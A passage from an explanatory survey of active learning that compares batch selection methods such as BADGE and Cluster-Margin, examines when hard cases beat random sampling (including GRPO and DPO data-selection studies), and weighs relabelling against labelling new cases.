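BatchBALD's estimates get noisier as the batch grows, and performance dropped slightly at a batch size of 40. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov, 2023) presents an approximation that needs less computation for larger batches. BatchBALD also works poorly when some classes are much more common than others in the test data, because it is designed to learn about all classes regardless of how often they occur. It also fails, for the same reason as BALD, if all the versions of the network miss the same clue.

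### BADGE

Ash and colleagues' method, BADGE, looks for cases that would change the network a lot and in different ways. It uses gradients, which describe how training on a labelled case would adjust the network's parameters:

1. For each case in the pool, the program treats the model's most likely class as the true label.
2. It calculates the gradient for the network's last layer. For each class, this is the case's representation z multiplied by P(class), or by P(class) − 1 for the most likely class.
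3. It picks the first case at random.
4. It draws each further case with a probability proportional to the squared distance between its gradient and the nearest gradient already selected.

Uncertain cases have long gradients. With two classes and the same z, a case predicted with 50% confidence has a gradient 50 times as long as one predicted with 99% confidence. The true label, whatever it is, would produce a gradient at least as long as the assumed label does. Confident predictions have gradients close to zero and to each other, so those cases are rarely drawn. Near-duplicates also have similar gradients, so selecting one makes the others unlikely to be selected.

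BADGE does not maximise an explicit f, but it has no settings for balancing uncertainty against variety. This is useful because each setting a team tries may require labels on different cases.

Ash and colleagues tested batches of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 on 11 combinations of dataset and network. At the two smaller sizes, BADGE and plain margin sampling did best. At 10,000, margin sampling fell behind, while BADGE and core-set selection were among the best.

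BADGE needs more computation as the number of classes grows. With 1,000 classes and a representation of 768 numbers, each case has a gradient of 768,000 numbers, and the program has to update the distances after every pick. *Towards Multimodal Active Learning* (2025) describes an extreme example, matching images with texts, where almost every text is its own class. BADGE did worse there than the paper's own method, probably because distances between such long gradients are not very useful.

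Software errors can also distort comparisons. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026) notes that version 1.4.1 of small-text, a library for active learning on text, implements BADGE incorrectly, so BADGE results from that version do not show how well the method works.

### Cluster-Margin

Citovsky and colleagues at Google designed Cluster-Margin for batches too large for the other methods:

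1. Experts label a random starting set, and the team trains a first model.
2. A program uses this model's representations to group similar cases in the pool. It keeps merging the two closest clusters until the average distance between them exceeds a threshold. This step runs only once.
3. In each round, the program makes a shortlist of the cases with the smallest margins, up to ten times as many as the batch needs.
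4. It sorts the clusters on the shortlist from smallest to largest and takes one random case from each in turn. It then starts again with the smallest cluster that still has cases, until the batch is full.

So a cluster of 500 near-identical ads contributes one ad per pass, the same as a cluster of three. Google's clickbait project also grouped similar ads, but used the groups to find neighbouring ads with opposite labels.

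Clustering n cases takes time proportional to n² log n, but the program can cluster just the starting set and assign the other cases to those clusters. After that, each round takes little more time than sorting the pool. BADGE and core-set selection compare every selected case with the whole pool, so selecting a batch of 1 million from a pool of 9 million takes 9 trillion comparisons.

The main test in 2021 used Open Images, a collection of 9 million photos with almost 20,000 classes. Each label recorded whether a photo showed a given class. Training started with 300,000 labels and added either 100,000 or 1 million more in each of ten rounds. The labels already existed, so no annotators took part. The table shows the share of each rival's labels that Cluster-Margin needed to match that rival's best score.

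| Batch size | Margin | BADGE | Core-set | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 71% | 66% | 53% | 52% |
| 1,000,000 | 37% | 38% | 40% | 35% |

Cluster-Margin needed 29% fewer labels than the next best method in the smaller batches (920,000 instead of 1.3 million) and 60% fewer in the larger ones. The comparison with BADGE is less fair than the one with margin sampling. To keep each round under ten hours, Citovsky and colleagues split the pool at random into 20 or 200 parts and ran BADGE separately in each, so it could select near-duplicates from different parts. Core-set selection was limited in the same way in the larger batches. Margin sampling ran on the whole pool and differs from Cluster-Margin only in leaving out the clusters, so its column best shows what the clusters contribute.

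Cluster-Margin had a smaller advantage in batches of 5,000. It was best on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tied with margin sampling on SVHN. The method can fail if the first model groups unlike cases together, because the clusters never change. It also misses cases that the model gets wrong with high confidence, because they never reach the shortlist.

### Comparisons on features from pretrained models

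Many teams now run a large pretrained model over the pool once, store its representations, and retrain only a small classifier on top in each round. Retraining then takes so little time that the main reason left for large batches is the annotators' schedule. The stored representations also make distances between cases more meaningful.

Gupte, Aklilu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Active Learning in the Era of Vision Foundation Models*, tested this approach on CIFAR-100 with DINOv2, a pretrained image model, and batches of 100. They modified margin sampling in a simple way, shortlisting the 5,000 most uncertain images, grouping them into 100 clusters and taking the image nearest the centre of each. This raised second-round accuracy from 69.9% to 77.8%. The gain shrank to 1.8 percentage points by round 8 and 0.9 by round 16, so variety within the batch mattered most while the model had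 few labels.

PowerBALD is an even simpler remedy. It adds randomness to the selection by BALD scores, and was 2.5 points ahead of ordinary BALD in round 16. Core-set selection remained weak on these features. On Food101, a collection of food photos, it reached 80.8% in round 16, compared with 87.5% for random selection.

Results on text are similar. *No Free Lunch in Active Learning* compared selection rules on ten text tasks, using representations from seven language models. BADGE, entropy and margin sampling each won between 62% and 74% of their pairwise comparisons, and core-set selection won 15%. Margin sampling was usually best on simple tasks such as sorting news by topic, while BADGE and entropy did better on complex ones such as sorting banking requests into 77 kinds. BADGE also gained more than margin sampling from better representations. Win rates do not measure the size of the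 differences, which can be small. In *Active Learning via Vision-Language Model Adaptation with Open Data* (2025), BADGE averaged 63.2% accuracy over five image collections after six rounds, and core-set selection averaged 62.3%.

Core-set selection sometimes does well. In a comparison in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025), it finished at 64.0%, behind BADGE (64.6%) and Cluster-Margin (64.3%) but ahead of margin sampling (63.4%) and random selection (61.9%). In Gupta and Lopez's tests, it was the worst rule on CIFAR-10 but the best for predicting diamond prices, where its error was about a quarter lower than with random selection.

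A team usually cannot know in advance which rule will suit its data. Gupta and Lopez's method, FractAL, therefore divides each batch among several rules. After retraining, it estimates how much each rule's cases reduced the error on a validation set and gives the more useful rules a larger share of the next batch. FractAL matched or beat random selection in all seven tests, while every earlier method for choosing between rules did worse than random selection at least once. On CIFAR-10 the gain was modest, with 70.2% accuracy against 69.4%. The validation set also needs labels, which take up the same experts' time.

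### Larger batches or more rounds

Even a varied batch has a disadvantage. In a batch of 100, the program picks the last case without the labels for the other 99, which might have changed its choice. Kirsch and colleagues argue that, under ideal conditions, no batch method can do better than choosing one case at a time and retraining after each label.

The example of 1,000 blood samples from the first section shows how large the loss can be. The best batch of b samples divides the remaining range into b + 1 equal parts, so each round divides the number of possible boundaries by b + 1. Choosing b samples one at a time, each after seeing the previous label, would divide it by 2^b.

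| Batch size | Places left after ten labels | Rounds to find the boundary | Labels to find it, in full batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 14 |
| 5 | 28 | 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 91 | 3 | 30 |

These batches contain no near-duplicates, so the extra labels are purely the price of choosing without the latest answers. Whether the price is worth paying depends on the waiting time:

Total time = labels × time per label + rounds × time to retrain and select

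If a label takes an hour and each round adds a day, finding the boundary takes 102 hours in batches of ten and 250 hours one label at a time. If each round adds only ten minutes, single labels are faster, at about 12 hours compared with 30. Several annotators working in parallel can label a batch in less time, which makes batches more favourable again.

The scores also go out of date faster when the training set is small, because each batch changes the set more. A batch of 100 doubles a training set of 100 cases but adds only 10% to a set of 1,000. A team can therefore start with small batches and use larger ones as the training set grows.

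Variety can also only help so much. For models that separate classes with a straight line or plane, Citovsky and colleagues proved that on some data no way of choosing k cases can shrink the range of models still possible by more than a factor of order log k, compared with k random cases. Log k grows slowly, only doubling when the batch grows from 1,000 cases to 1 million.

Small batches can save much of the waiting time with little loss of accuracy. In a materials-modelling task, *Diversity-Aware Batch-Mode Active Learning for Efficient Sampling in Data-Driven Constitutive Modeling* (2026) cut the running time from about six hours to three by selecting two cases at a time. In *Topology-Aware Active Learning on Graphs* (2025), batches of 15 images lowered accuracy almost not at all when the starting set was well chosen, but much more when it was random.

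Lourentzou, Gruhl and Welch (2018), in *Exploring the Efficiency of Batch Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Relation Extraction*, found that selecting up to about five sentences at a time worked as well as selecting one. They also had annotators work on a batch selected by the slightly older model while the new model trained. This removed the wait between rounds and cut the total time by about half without reducing performance.

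## When hard cases beat a random sample

Most of the rules described so far favour cases that are hard for the current model. They are worth using only if they beat random selection, and they often do not. Random selection requires no extra computation and keeps the training set similar to the pool. Whether hard cases do better depends mainly on how many labels the team already has and whether the model can learn from the cases it gets wrong.

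### Few labels or many

Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, argue that small and large budgets call for opposite rules, with typical cases first and unusual or uncertain ones later. Their theory splits the cases into an easy region and a hard region, which the model learns separately. The error in both regions follows the same curve E, but a label in the hard region achieves only a fraction α of what a label in the easy region does. If a share p of all cases is easy, then

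Total error = p × E(easy labels) + (1 − p) × E(α × hard labels)

A random sample of m labels contains about pm easy ones and (1 − p)m hard ones. Swapping a hard label for an easy one lowers the total error as long as

p × |E′(pm)| > α(1 − p) × |E′(α(1 − p)m)|

where |E′| is the steepness of the curve. In their example, 80% of the cases are easy, α is 0.1 and the error falls as e^−m. At the start, the left side is 0.8 and the right side is 0.02, so an easy label is worth 40 times as much as a hard one. After ten labels, the left side has dropped to 0.0003 but the right side only to 0.016, and a hard label is worth about 60 times as much as an easy one. The switch comes just before the fifth label. It happens because the model learns the easy region quickly, so diminishing returns set in there first.

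The proof covers errors that fall faster than any power of the number of labels, while measured errors often fall more slowly. But the switch does not require an exponential curve, since it also occurs when E is 1/(1 + m), at about eight labels. A more serious limitation is the assumption that enough labels will bring the error to zero in both regions, which fails if many of the hard cases are ambiguous.

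Hacohen and colleagues tested the idea on image collections, with one to ten labels per class in each round. Their method, TypiClust, uses a network trained without labels to represent the images and divides them into clusters. From each of the largest clusters that have no label yet, it then takes the most typical image, meaning the one whose 20 nearest neighbours are closest to it. With so few labels per round, margin and entropy sampling, BALD, BADGE and core-set selection did no better than random selection, and sometimes worse. Hacohen and colleagues cite several earlier studies with the same result, including one by Mittal and colleagues from 2019.

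TypiClust did much better than all of these rules. With ten labels on CIFAR-10 and a training method that also learns from unlabelled images, it reached 93.2% accuracy. Hacohen and colleagues report this as a 39.4% improvement over random selection. TypiClust fell behind when the labelling budget was large.

The usual explanation for these failures is that a barely trained network cannot judge its own uncertainty. To test this, Hacohen and colleagues used the margins from a network trained on all the CIFAR-10 labels to choose images for a new network that started with ten labels. Choosing those with the smallest margins did even worse than ordinary uncertainty sampling. Hard images are therefore a poor choice when a network has so few labels, even if they can be identified reliably.

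Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, found the same switch in a related problem, choosing which part of a labelled dataset to train on. Their theory uses a perceptron, a simple classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary, and counts a case as hard if it lies close to the true boundary. When the dataset was small relative to the number of parameters, keeping the hardest cases was worse than keeping a random subset, and keeping the easiest was best. With a large dataset, keeping the hardest was best. An image network trained on parts of CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern. Hard cases help locate the boundary precisely, which is useful only once the model has learned its rough position, and easy cases are enough to teach that.

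With random selection, the perceptron's error is inversely proportional to the number of training cases. The theory also predicts that if the team always keeps the same share of the dataset, say the hardest 20%, the error falls exponentially at first and then returns to this slower rate. To sustain the exponential fall, the team has to select from increasingly large datasets and keep a smaller share each time.

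These results do not carry over directly to choosing which cases to label, because the established difficulty measures that Sorscher and colleagues tested all require the true labels. Most of them also worked poorly on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photos. But Sorscher and colleagues also developed a measure that needs no labels, and it performed about as well as the best established one.

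Neither theory can predict where the switch will fall for a particular project. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) describes a test called SelectAL, which compares one low-budget rule and one high-budget rule with random selection to infer which kind suits the current budget. Using a different pair of rules did not change its decisions. In the same experiments, a reversed version of TypiClust that picks the most atypical images beat random selection at high budgets, although other rules did better.

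### Cases the model cannot learn

Even with plenty of labels, choosing hard cases is of little use if the model can't learn them. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested least confidence, entropy, BALD and core-set selection on visual question answering, where a model answers questions about images. They used five models and four datasets, with starting sets of 5% to 50% of the pool. Apart from a slight gain for least confidence with one model on a small sports dataset, these selection rules matched random selection at best.

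To find the cause, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on the whole pool and tracked the probability it gave the right answer to each question. For 25–30% of the questions, this probability stayed low throughout training. They call these questions collective outliers, meaning groups of similar cases that differ from the rest of the data and that the model fails to learn. Questions in one group require reading text in the image ("What is the first word on the black car?"). Others require outside knowledge or have several right answers, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf holds many things. The researchers inspected a random sample of 100 hard questions and found that all of them belonged to such groups, and that wrong labels were too rare to explain the problem.

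Labelling these questions does not make them easier for the model, so uncertainty sampling keeps picking them, as it does with ambiguous cases. Core-set selection also keeps picking them, because the model never learns to represent them as similar to the labelled cases.

When Karamcheti and colleagues removed the worst half of the pool, mostly collective outliers, the selection rules needed a third to a half as many labels as random selection. Removing a quarter of the pool helped less, and removing a tenth helped least. This is good evidence that the outliers were holding the selection rules back, but removing them is not yet a remedy, because finding them took labels for the whole pool.

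Snijders, Kiela and Margatina (2023), in *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference*, found the same problem in a text task. The model reads two passages and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The pool contained 20,000 cases from each of three datasets, SNLI, ANLI and WANLI. Training started with 500 labels and added 500 in each of seven rounds. Snijders and colleagues then repeated the experiment without the hardest quarter of the pool. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after the removal. The pool contained no MNLI cases.

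| Test set | Random | Entropy | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.3 → 85.9 | 84.3 → 85.9 | 85.8 → 86.3 |
| ANLI | 37.9 → 37.8 | 38.4 → 38.6 | 36.1 → 36.9 |
| WANLI | 67.2 → 67.7 | 66.3 → 67.4 | 65.9 → 68.4 |
| MNLI | 74.4 → 74.2 | 75.6 → 77.8 | 74.3 → 75.8 |

Averaged over the four test sets, entropy sampling went from level with random selection to one point ahead, and BALD went from 0.7 points behind to about half a point ahead. Both rules improved on every test set. Their lead over random selection is less certain, because the standard deviation between repeated runs was about two points on some test sets.

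Some hard cases were useful. Snijders and colleagues sorted the pool into easy, medium, hard and "impossible" cases and trained models on 4,000 cases from different groups. A model trained only on hard and impossible cases scored 34% on SNLI, about the same as guessing among three answers, while one trained on easy and medium cases scored 86%. On ANLI, the most difficult test set, medium and hard cases gave the best result, 39.1%, compared with 36.9% for easy and medium ones. The impossible cases in SNLI and WANLI often had wrong labels or no clear answer. Those in ANLI more often required skills the model lacked, such as calculating with dates. Snijders and colleagues recommend training on cases about as difficult as the test cases, but leaving out those the model can't learn.

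Average accuracy can also hide gains on hard cases. With the full pool, a model trained using entropy sampling got 45.3% of the hard test cases right, compared with 42.4% for random selection. On the easy cases, it got 89.1% right, compared with 90.8%. A team whose serious errors are mostly on hard cases might prefer entropy sampling even though its average accuracy is no better.

### Maths problems with checkable answers

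A language model can also learn from its own attempts at a problem. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of answers to the same problem and a program gives each one a reward, for example 1 if the final number is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then uses the difference from the group's average:

Advantage of an answer = its reward − average reward of the group

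Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) tested which problems are best for this kind of training. They used GSM8K, which has 7,473 grade-school maths problems for training, and Shuffled Objects, a set of puzzles about who holds which object after a series of swaps. Each model first tried every maths problem five times and every puzzle ten times, and the share of right answers served as the difficulty score. They then trained the model on 10% of the problems, choosing the hardest, the easiest, those of medium difficulty or a random sample.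 Every run had 1,000 steps, with one problem and a group of eight answers per step. The table shows the gain in accuracy in percentage points.

| Task and model | Easiest | Medium | Random | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| GSM8K, Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Shuffled Objects, Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | −3.2 | −1.6 | 13.6 |
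| Shuffled Objects, Qwen3-14B | 3.2 | 10.1 | 12.5 | 22.4 |
| Shuffled Objects, Phi-4 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 28.8 | 32.8 |

The hardest problems gave the best results in all six comparisons. Pikus and colleagues emphasise the gap between hard and easy problems, which averages 28 points on GSM8K. A team without a selection rule would use a random sample, though, and the hardest problems beat that by only 4.7, 4.6 and 1.1 points. On a fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, the margin was 1.0 point (40.3 against 39.4). If the models were tested on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, a one-point gap is about 13 problems and could easily be due to chance. Pikus and colleagues give no error bars.

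The margins on Shuffled Objects are larger, but the task had only 125 training puzzles, so each model trained on 12 of them. Another random draw of 12 might have done much better or worse.

The advantage of hard problems comes from the way GRPO learns. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of eight contains both right and wrong answers is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

The chance that eight attempts at a problem include both a success and a failure is 99% if the model solves it half the time, but only 34% at a success rate of 5% or 95%. Very hard problems therefore start out no more useful than very easy ones. They become more useful during training, as the model's success rate on them rises towards 50% while its rate on the easy ones approaches 100%.

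Pikus and colleagues measured the share of training steps that had mixed groups. On GSM8K, it was 30–40% for the hardest problems, 18–22% for random ones and 4–8% for the easiest. Across all models and subsets, this share accounted for about two thirds of the variation in gains (R² = 0.66). Medium problems produced slightly more mixed groups than random ones on GSM8K, yet the random sample gave larger gains on all three models in the table, so the share of mixed groups cannot be the whole explanation. The random sample may have benefited from covering the full range of difficulty.

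In a second experiment, Pikus and colleagues split 1,000 GSM8K problems by whether the model's success rate was below 25%. Qwen3-4B reached 84% accuracy after training on the 409 problems below 25%, compared with 70% for the other 591 and 77% for all 1,000. Phi-4 showed a similar pattern, with 92%, 80% and 85% respectively. But for Qwen3-8B, training on the low-success problems was only one point better than training on the full set on GSM8K, and three points worse on Shuffled Objects.

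Pikus and colleagues also tested the Qwen3-4B models on the much harder AIME 2025 maths competition. The model trained on the hardest problems solved 40.0% of the questions at least once in eight attempts, compared with 33.3% for both the untrained model and the one trained on a random sample. The test had only 15 questions, so the difference is six questions against five, which is no evidence that the gains from training on hard problems carry over to harder tests.

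Pikus and colleagues recommend spending annotation budgets on hard problems, but their difficulty score requires the right answer to every problem in the pool. A team that still has to pay for the answers would need a substitute score, such as how much the model's sampled answers vary, and the experiment does not show how well a substitute would work. The experiment does apply when a team already has the answers and is short of training time.

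### Preference pairs that are too difficult

A study of preference data came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a chatbot directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. Its loss for one pair is

Loss = −log [1 / (1 + e^−z)]

z = β × [log (P(preferred) / P₀(preferred)) − log (P(rejected) / P₀(rejected))]

P is the probability the model gives an answer, P₀ is that probability before DPO training, and β is a fixed setting. A positive z means that training has moved the model towards the preferred answer. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, where each answer's score is β times the change in its log-probability.

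Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measured the difficulty of a pair by its loss on models that had not trained on it. They split the data in half at random, trained one model on each half and computed its loss on the other half. They did this three times and averaged the three losses for each pair. Ranking the pairs by average loss agreed closely with the order in which models learned to tell the better answer from the worse one (rank correlations of 0.92–0.93).

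Gao and colleagues then trained four models with 7–9 billion parameters on two sets of preference data, UltraFeedback and a smaller one from the company Argilla. The models did better when trained on only the easiest 50% or 60% of the pairs than when trained on all of them. On UltraFeedback, including the difficult pairs lowered the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's, by 9.4%. Sorting the easy pairs by difficulty instead of shuffling them made little difference, so the benefit came from leaving out the difficult pairs.

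In a separate comparison on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, using the easiest half raised the win rate from 12.5% to 28.9% for Mistral-7B and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama-3-8B. Longer answers contributed to these gains. After correcting for length, the gains were smaller but still large, from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama-3-8B.

Leaving out the difficult pairs lowered performance on other tasks. Mistral-7B scored 30.4% on GSM8K after DPO on all pairs, but 14.5% after DPO on the easiest half. Gao and colleagues say this happened because many of the difficult pairs were about maths and because the model often gave the right answer in the wrong format. Using the easiest 60% brought the score back to 28.6%.

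The experiments used all the pairs in random order as the baseline, not a random half. They therefore show that some difficult pairs do harm, but they don't measure how much better easy pairs are than a random sample of equal size. Like the GRPO experiments, they needed labels for every pair before selecting any.

### Why the two studies disagree

Label errors and ambiguity probably account for part of the harm from difficult pairs, since a pair with the wrong label will look difficult. Gao and colleagues concluded that errors were not the main cause, because reversing the labels of the most difficult 40% of the Argilla pairs did not prevent the fall in performance. But reversing them would have helped only if most of those labels were wrong. If 30% were wrong, reversing all of them would raise the share of wrong labels to 70%, and if annotators were split evenly, it would change nothing.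 The damage was also greater on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain wrong labels, than on the cleaner Argilla set.

Gao and colleagues favor another explanation, that the difficult pairs exceed what the model can learn. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5 on growing shares of the Argilla data, starting with the easiest pairs. The best share was 64% for the model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for 7 billion and 81% for 14 billion. If wrong labels were the only problem, the best share should be about the same for every size. These estimates come from curves fitted to only ten runs per size, but they rise steadily with model size. The 7-billion model's own difficulty scores also worked slightly better for it than the 3-billion model's scores did.

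The training method, as well as capacity, helps explain why hard maths problems were useful under GRPO. A program checks the answers, and when a problem is beyond the model, all eight answers are wrong and the model does not change. The step is wasted but does no damage. DPO lacks this protection because a pair's effect on the model is proportional to 1/(1 + e^z), which is 12% of its maximum at z = 2, 50% at z = 0 and 88% at z = −2. The pairs that contradict the model most strongly therefore have the most influence, whether the label is right, wrong or a matter of taste.

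This difference in training is the most likely reason for the conflicting results, but that is an inference, because neither study trained with both methods on the same cases. Label quality and model size determine how many harmful pairs a dataset contains. The studies also selected different amounts of data. Pikus and colleagues kept the hardest 10% of the problems, whereas Gao and colleagues mostly removed the hardest 40% or 50% of the pairs.

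Part of the GRPO gain may also come from learning the expected answer format, which a model could learn from almost any set of problems, hard or easy. Qwen3-14B improved by 39.4 points on GSM8K, so it must have started at 60.6% or lower. Gao and colleagues measured 82% for Qwen-2.5-7B, an older model half the size, though with a different prompt.

Selecting hard problems once, before training, may not be the best way to use this mechanism either. Pikus and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sun and colleagues that updated the selection during GRPO training, favouring problems that were moderately difficult for the current model. Combined with reusing recent answers, this cut the time to reach a given performance by 25–65%. Moderately difficult problems also produce mixed groups most often.

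### How well benchmarks predict real projects

Nearly all of these experiments are simulations on data that already have labels. Margatina and Aletras (2023), in *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning*, argue that such simulations can make active learning look better or worse, compared with random selection, than it would in practice.

Simulations may understate the value of selection because published datasets have usually been cleaned. If the remaining cases are similar, any subset of them will train about the same model. If a dataset still contains junk, an uncertainty rule may keep selecting it, while a real team would notice and throw it out. Margatina and Aletras hypothesize that simulations are more likely to understate the value of selection than to overstate it.

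Simulations may overstate the benefit of choosing hard cases. Researchers often use the known labels to build a balanced starting set, which a real team could not do. Simulations also treat every label as equally quick to produce, although cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. If uncertainty sampling needs 20% fewer labels than random selection but each label takes 30% longer, it uses 4% more of the experts' time.

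The gains from a selection rule may also fail to transfer to other models. Margatina and Aletras summarise a 2019 study by Lowell, Lipton and Wallace, which found that gains on one model and task did not reliably recur on others. Cases selected with one type of network could be worse than a random sample for training another type. This matters because people often keep using a labelled dataset after they have replaced the model that helped select it.

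Weak training can make selection look more valuable than it is. Comparing five rules on five datasets, with ten rounds and five repetitions, means training 1,250 models, so researchers seldom tune each one. *nnActive* (Lüth, Traub and colleagues, 2025) cites Mittal and colleagues (2019) and Munjal and colleagues (2022), among others, to show that configuring a model well is itself a simple way to reduce the number of labels needed. A gain over random selection is convincing only if it persists with a well-configured model.

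Lüth and colleagues also tested how much the results depend on the random baseline. They compared eight selection methods for segmenting three-dimensional medical scans, a task in which an expert outlines organs or tumours. The comparison covered four datasets and three budget sizes, and took more than 7,500 training runs. The program selected small blocks for labelling instead of whole scans. Most of a scan is background, so plain random selection often picks blocks with nothing to outline. They therefore added a baseline that imitates an expert looking through a scan for a randomly chosen structure, and makes sure that a set share of the blocks contains such structures.

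Every selection method beat plain random selection, but none reliably beat the improved random version. Much of their apparent benefit may therefore have come from avoiding empty background, which can be done without a model. Entropy performed best overall, but Lüth and colleagues warn that it probably also requires the most work, because it tends to pick blocks with more to outline. The selection methods did better with longer training and smaller batches. *Finally Outshining the Random Baseline* (2026) builds on the same framework and, as its title indicates, presents a method that beats random selection.

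A team can't easily compare several selection rules on its own data, because each rule would pick different cases and the test would use the annotation budget several times over. Lüth and colleagues call this the validation paradox.

Uncertainty about savings has also discouraged adoption of active learning. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025) reports a survey of language-processing researchers and practitioners, who expected labelled data to remain important and active learning to remain relevant alongside large language models. As in a similar survey more than 15 years earlier, the main obstacles were complicated setup, inadequate tools and doubt about whether the method would reduce costs.

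## Relabelling an old case or labelling a new one

All the selection rules compared so far use each label on a new case. When annotators make mistakes, the next label may be more useful on an old case, where it can remove an error. The better choice depends on how quickly extra labels on the same case remove errors and how much the model is still learning from new cases.

### What a majority vote gains

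Suppose annotators answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, give the probability that the majority of 2N + 1 annotators is right:

P(majority right) = Σ C(2N + 1, i) × p^(2N + 1 − i) × (1 − p)^i, summed from i = 0 to N

Here i is the number of wrong answers, and C(2N + 1, i) is the number of ways to choose which annotators give them. With three annotators and p at 70%, all three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1%, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time.

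| Labels per case | p = 55% | p = 70% | p = 90% | Gain per extra label at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 70.0% | 90.0% | |
| 3 | 57.5% | 78.4% | 97.2% | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 59.3% | 83.7% | 99.1% | 2.6 points |
| 7 | 60.8% | 87.4% | 99.7% | 1.9 points |

If annotators are right 70% of the time, 900 labels can cover either 900 cases once, with about 270 errors, or 300 cases three times, with about 65 errors after a majority vote. Going from three labels per case to seven would cut the number of cases by more than half and raise label accuracy by another nine percentage points.

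A second label alone doesn't improve accuracy. If it agrees with the first, the answer stays the same, and if it disagrees, there is a tie. Both labels are right 49% of the time, and breaking ties with a coin flip gives the right answer in another 21% of cases. The total is 70%, the same as for a single label. The whole gain comes with the third label, so rules that count only the next label's benefit can undervalue relabelling.

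A team can save labels by asking for a third opinion only when the first two disagree. They disagree 42% of the time, so reaching the same 78.4% takes 2.42 labels per case instead of three. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) extends this idea by collecting labels for an image only until the estimated confidence in its label passes a threshold. In simulations with the more accurate of two groups of annotators, its method needed 2.75 labels per image, compared with 4.78 for the method that needed the next fewest. At those rates, 15,000 labels would cover about 5,450 images instead of 3,140.

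Returns also diminish when there is no single right answer. Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, studied three collections of dialogues that several people had labelled for emotion. They measured how much each additional vote on a line of dialogue improved the prediction of another annotator's vote. The second additional vote improved the prediction only 32–38% as much as the first.

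### When errors are not independent

*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) points out that majority voting implicitly assumes annotators are equally reliable and make independent errors. Suppose every annotator mislabels the same one case in five and is right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Each annotator is still right 70% of the time overall. But majority voting is now right 76.6% of the time with three votes, 78.7% with five and 79.5% with seven, and its accuracy can't exceed 80% with any number of votes.

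Real annotators share errors. For *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) hired ten crowd workers to sort 3,000 news articles into four topics. The workers were right 74% of the time on average. If their errors were independent, all ten would be wrong on fewer than one article in 700,000, but they were all wrong on 89 of the 3,000. One of these articles is about currency traders expecting the dollar to fall. The dataset labels it "World", while nine workers chose "Business" and one chose "Sports". "Business" seems at least as reasonable, so the dataset's labels may be wrong for some of the 89.

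Asking the same expert twice is an extreme case of shared errors. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, showed people boxes of 50 to 100 asterisks for two seconds and asked how many there were. Among untrained people, averaging one person's ten estimates improved accuracy, and averaging ten people's estimates improved it more. A second group first had 12 practice rounds with feedback, which made their first estimates much more accurate. For this group, averaging one person's estimates no longer helped because those estimates hardly varied, but averaging different people's estimates still did. These people were not experts in the usual sense, and estimating a number differs from choosing a class, but the same reasoning would apply to any expert who gives nearly the same answer every time.

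A delay can make the second answer more independent of the first. *Measuring the crowd within again* describes an experiment by Vul and Pashler in which averaging a person's two guesses helped more when the guesses were three weeks apart. But in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators who rated how similar two answers were, and later saw some of the same pairs in reverse order, were highly consistent with themselves. Agreement between annotators was only modest.

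Few projects check whether annotators give the same answer to the same case at different times. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, of which 56 reported such a check. Without one, a team cannot tell whether an expert's second answer adds information or repeats an earlier mistake.

### When repeated labels improve the model

A more accurate training set does not always produce a better model than a larger one. Sheng and colleagues compared accuracy and size on 12 two-class datasets. They hid the true labels, generated noisy ones at a chosen accuracy, and trained decision trees, which classify a case through a series of yes-or-no tests.

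Either choice can improve the model more, as an example of classifying mushrooms shows. With 100 mushrooms and labels that were right 60% of the time, getting more labels for the same mushrooms helped more than adding new ones. Adding new mushrooms was better when there were 50 mushrooms and the labels were 80% right, because even perfect labels on such a small and fairly clean training set could not have improved the model much.

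Repeated labels look better when cases are expensive to obtain, as with medical scans. If obtaining a case costs three times as much as labelling it once, one case with five labels costs the same as two cases with one label each. At 60% accuracy, five labels per case with a majority vote beat single labels on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other. Using the votes as weights, so that a 3–2 split counted as 60% for one class and 40% for the other, often worked better than the majority vote. At 80% accuracy, the weights had no advantage over a simple majority.

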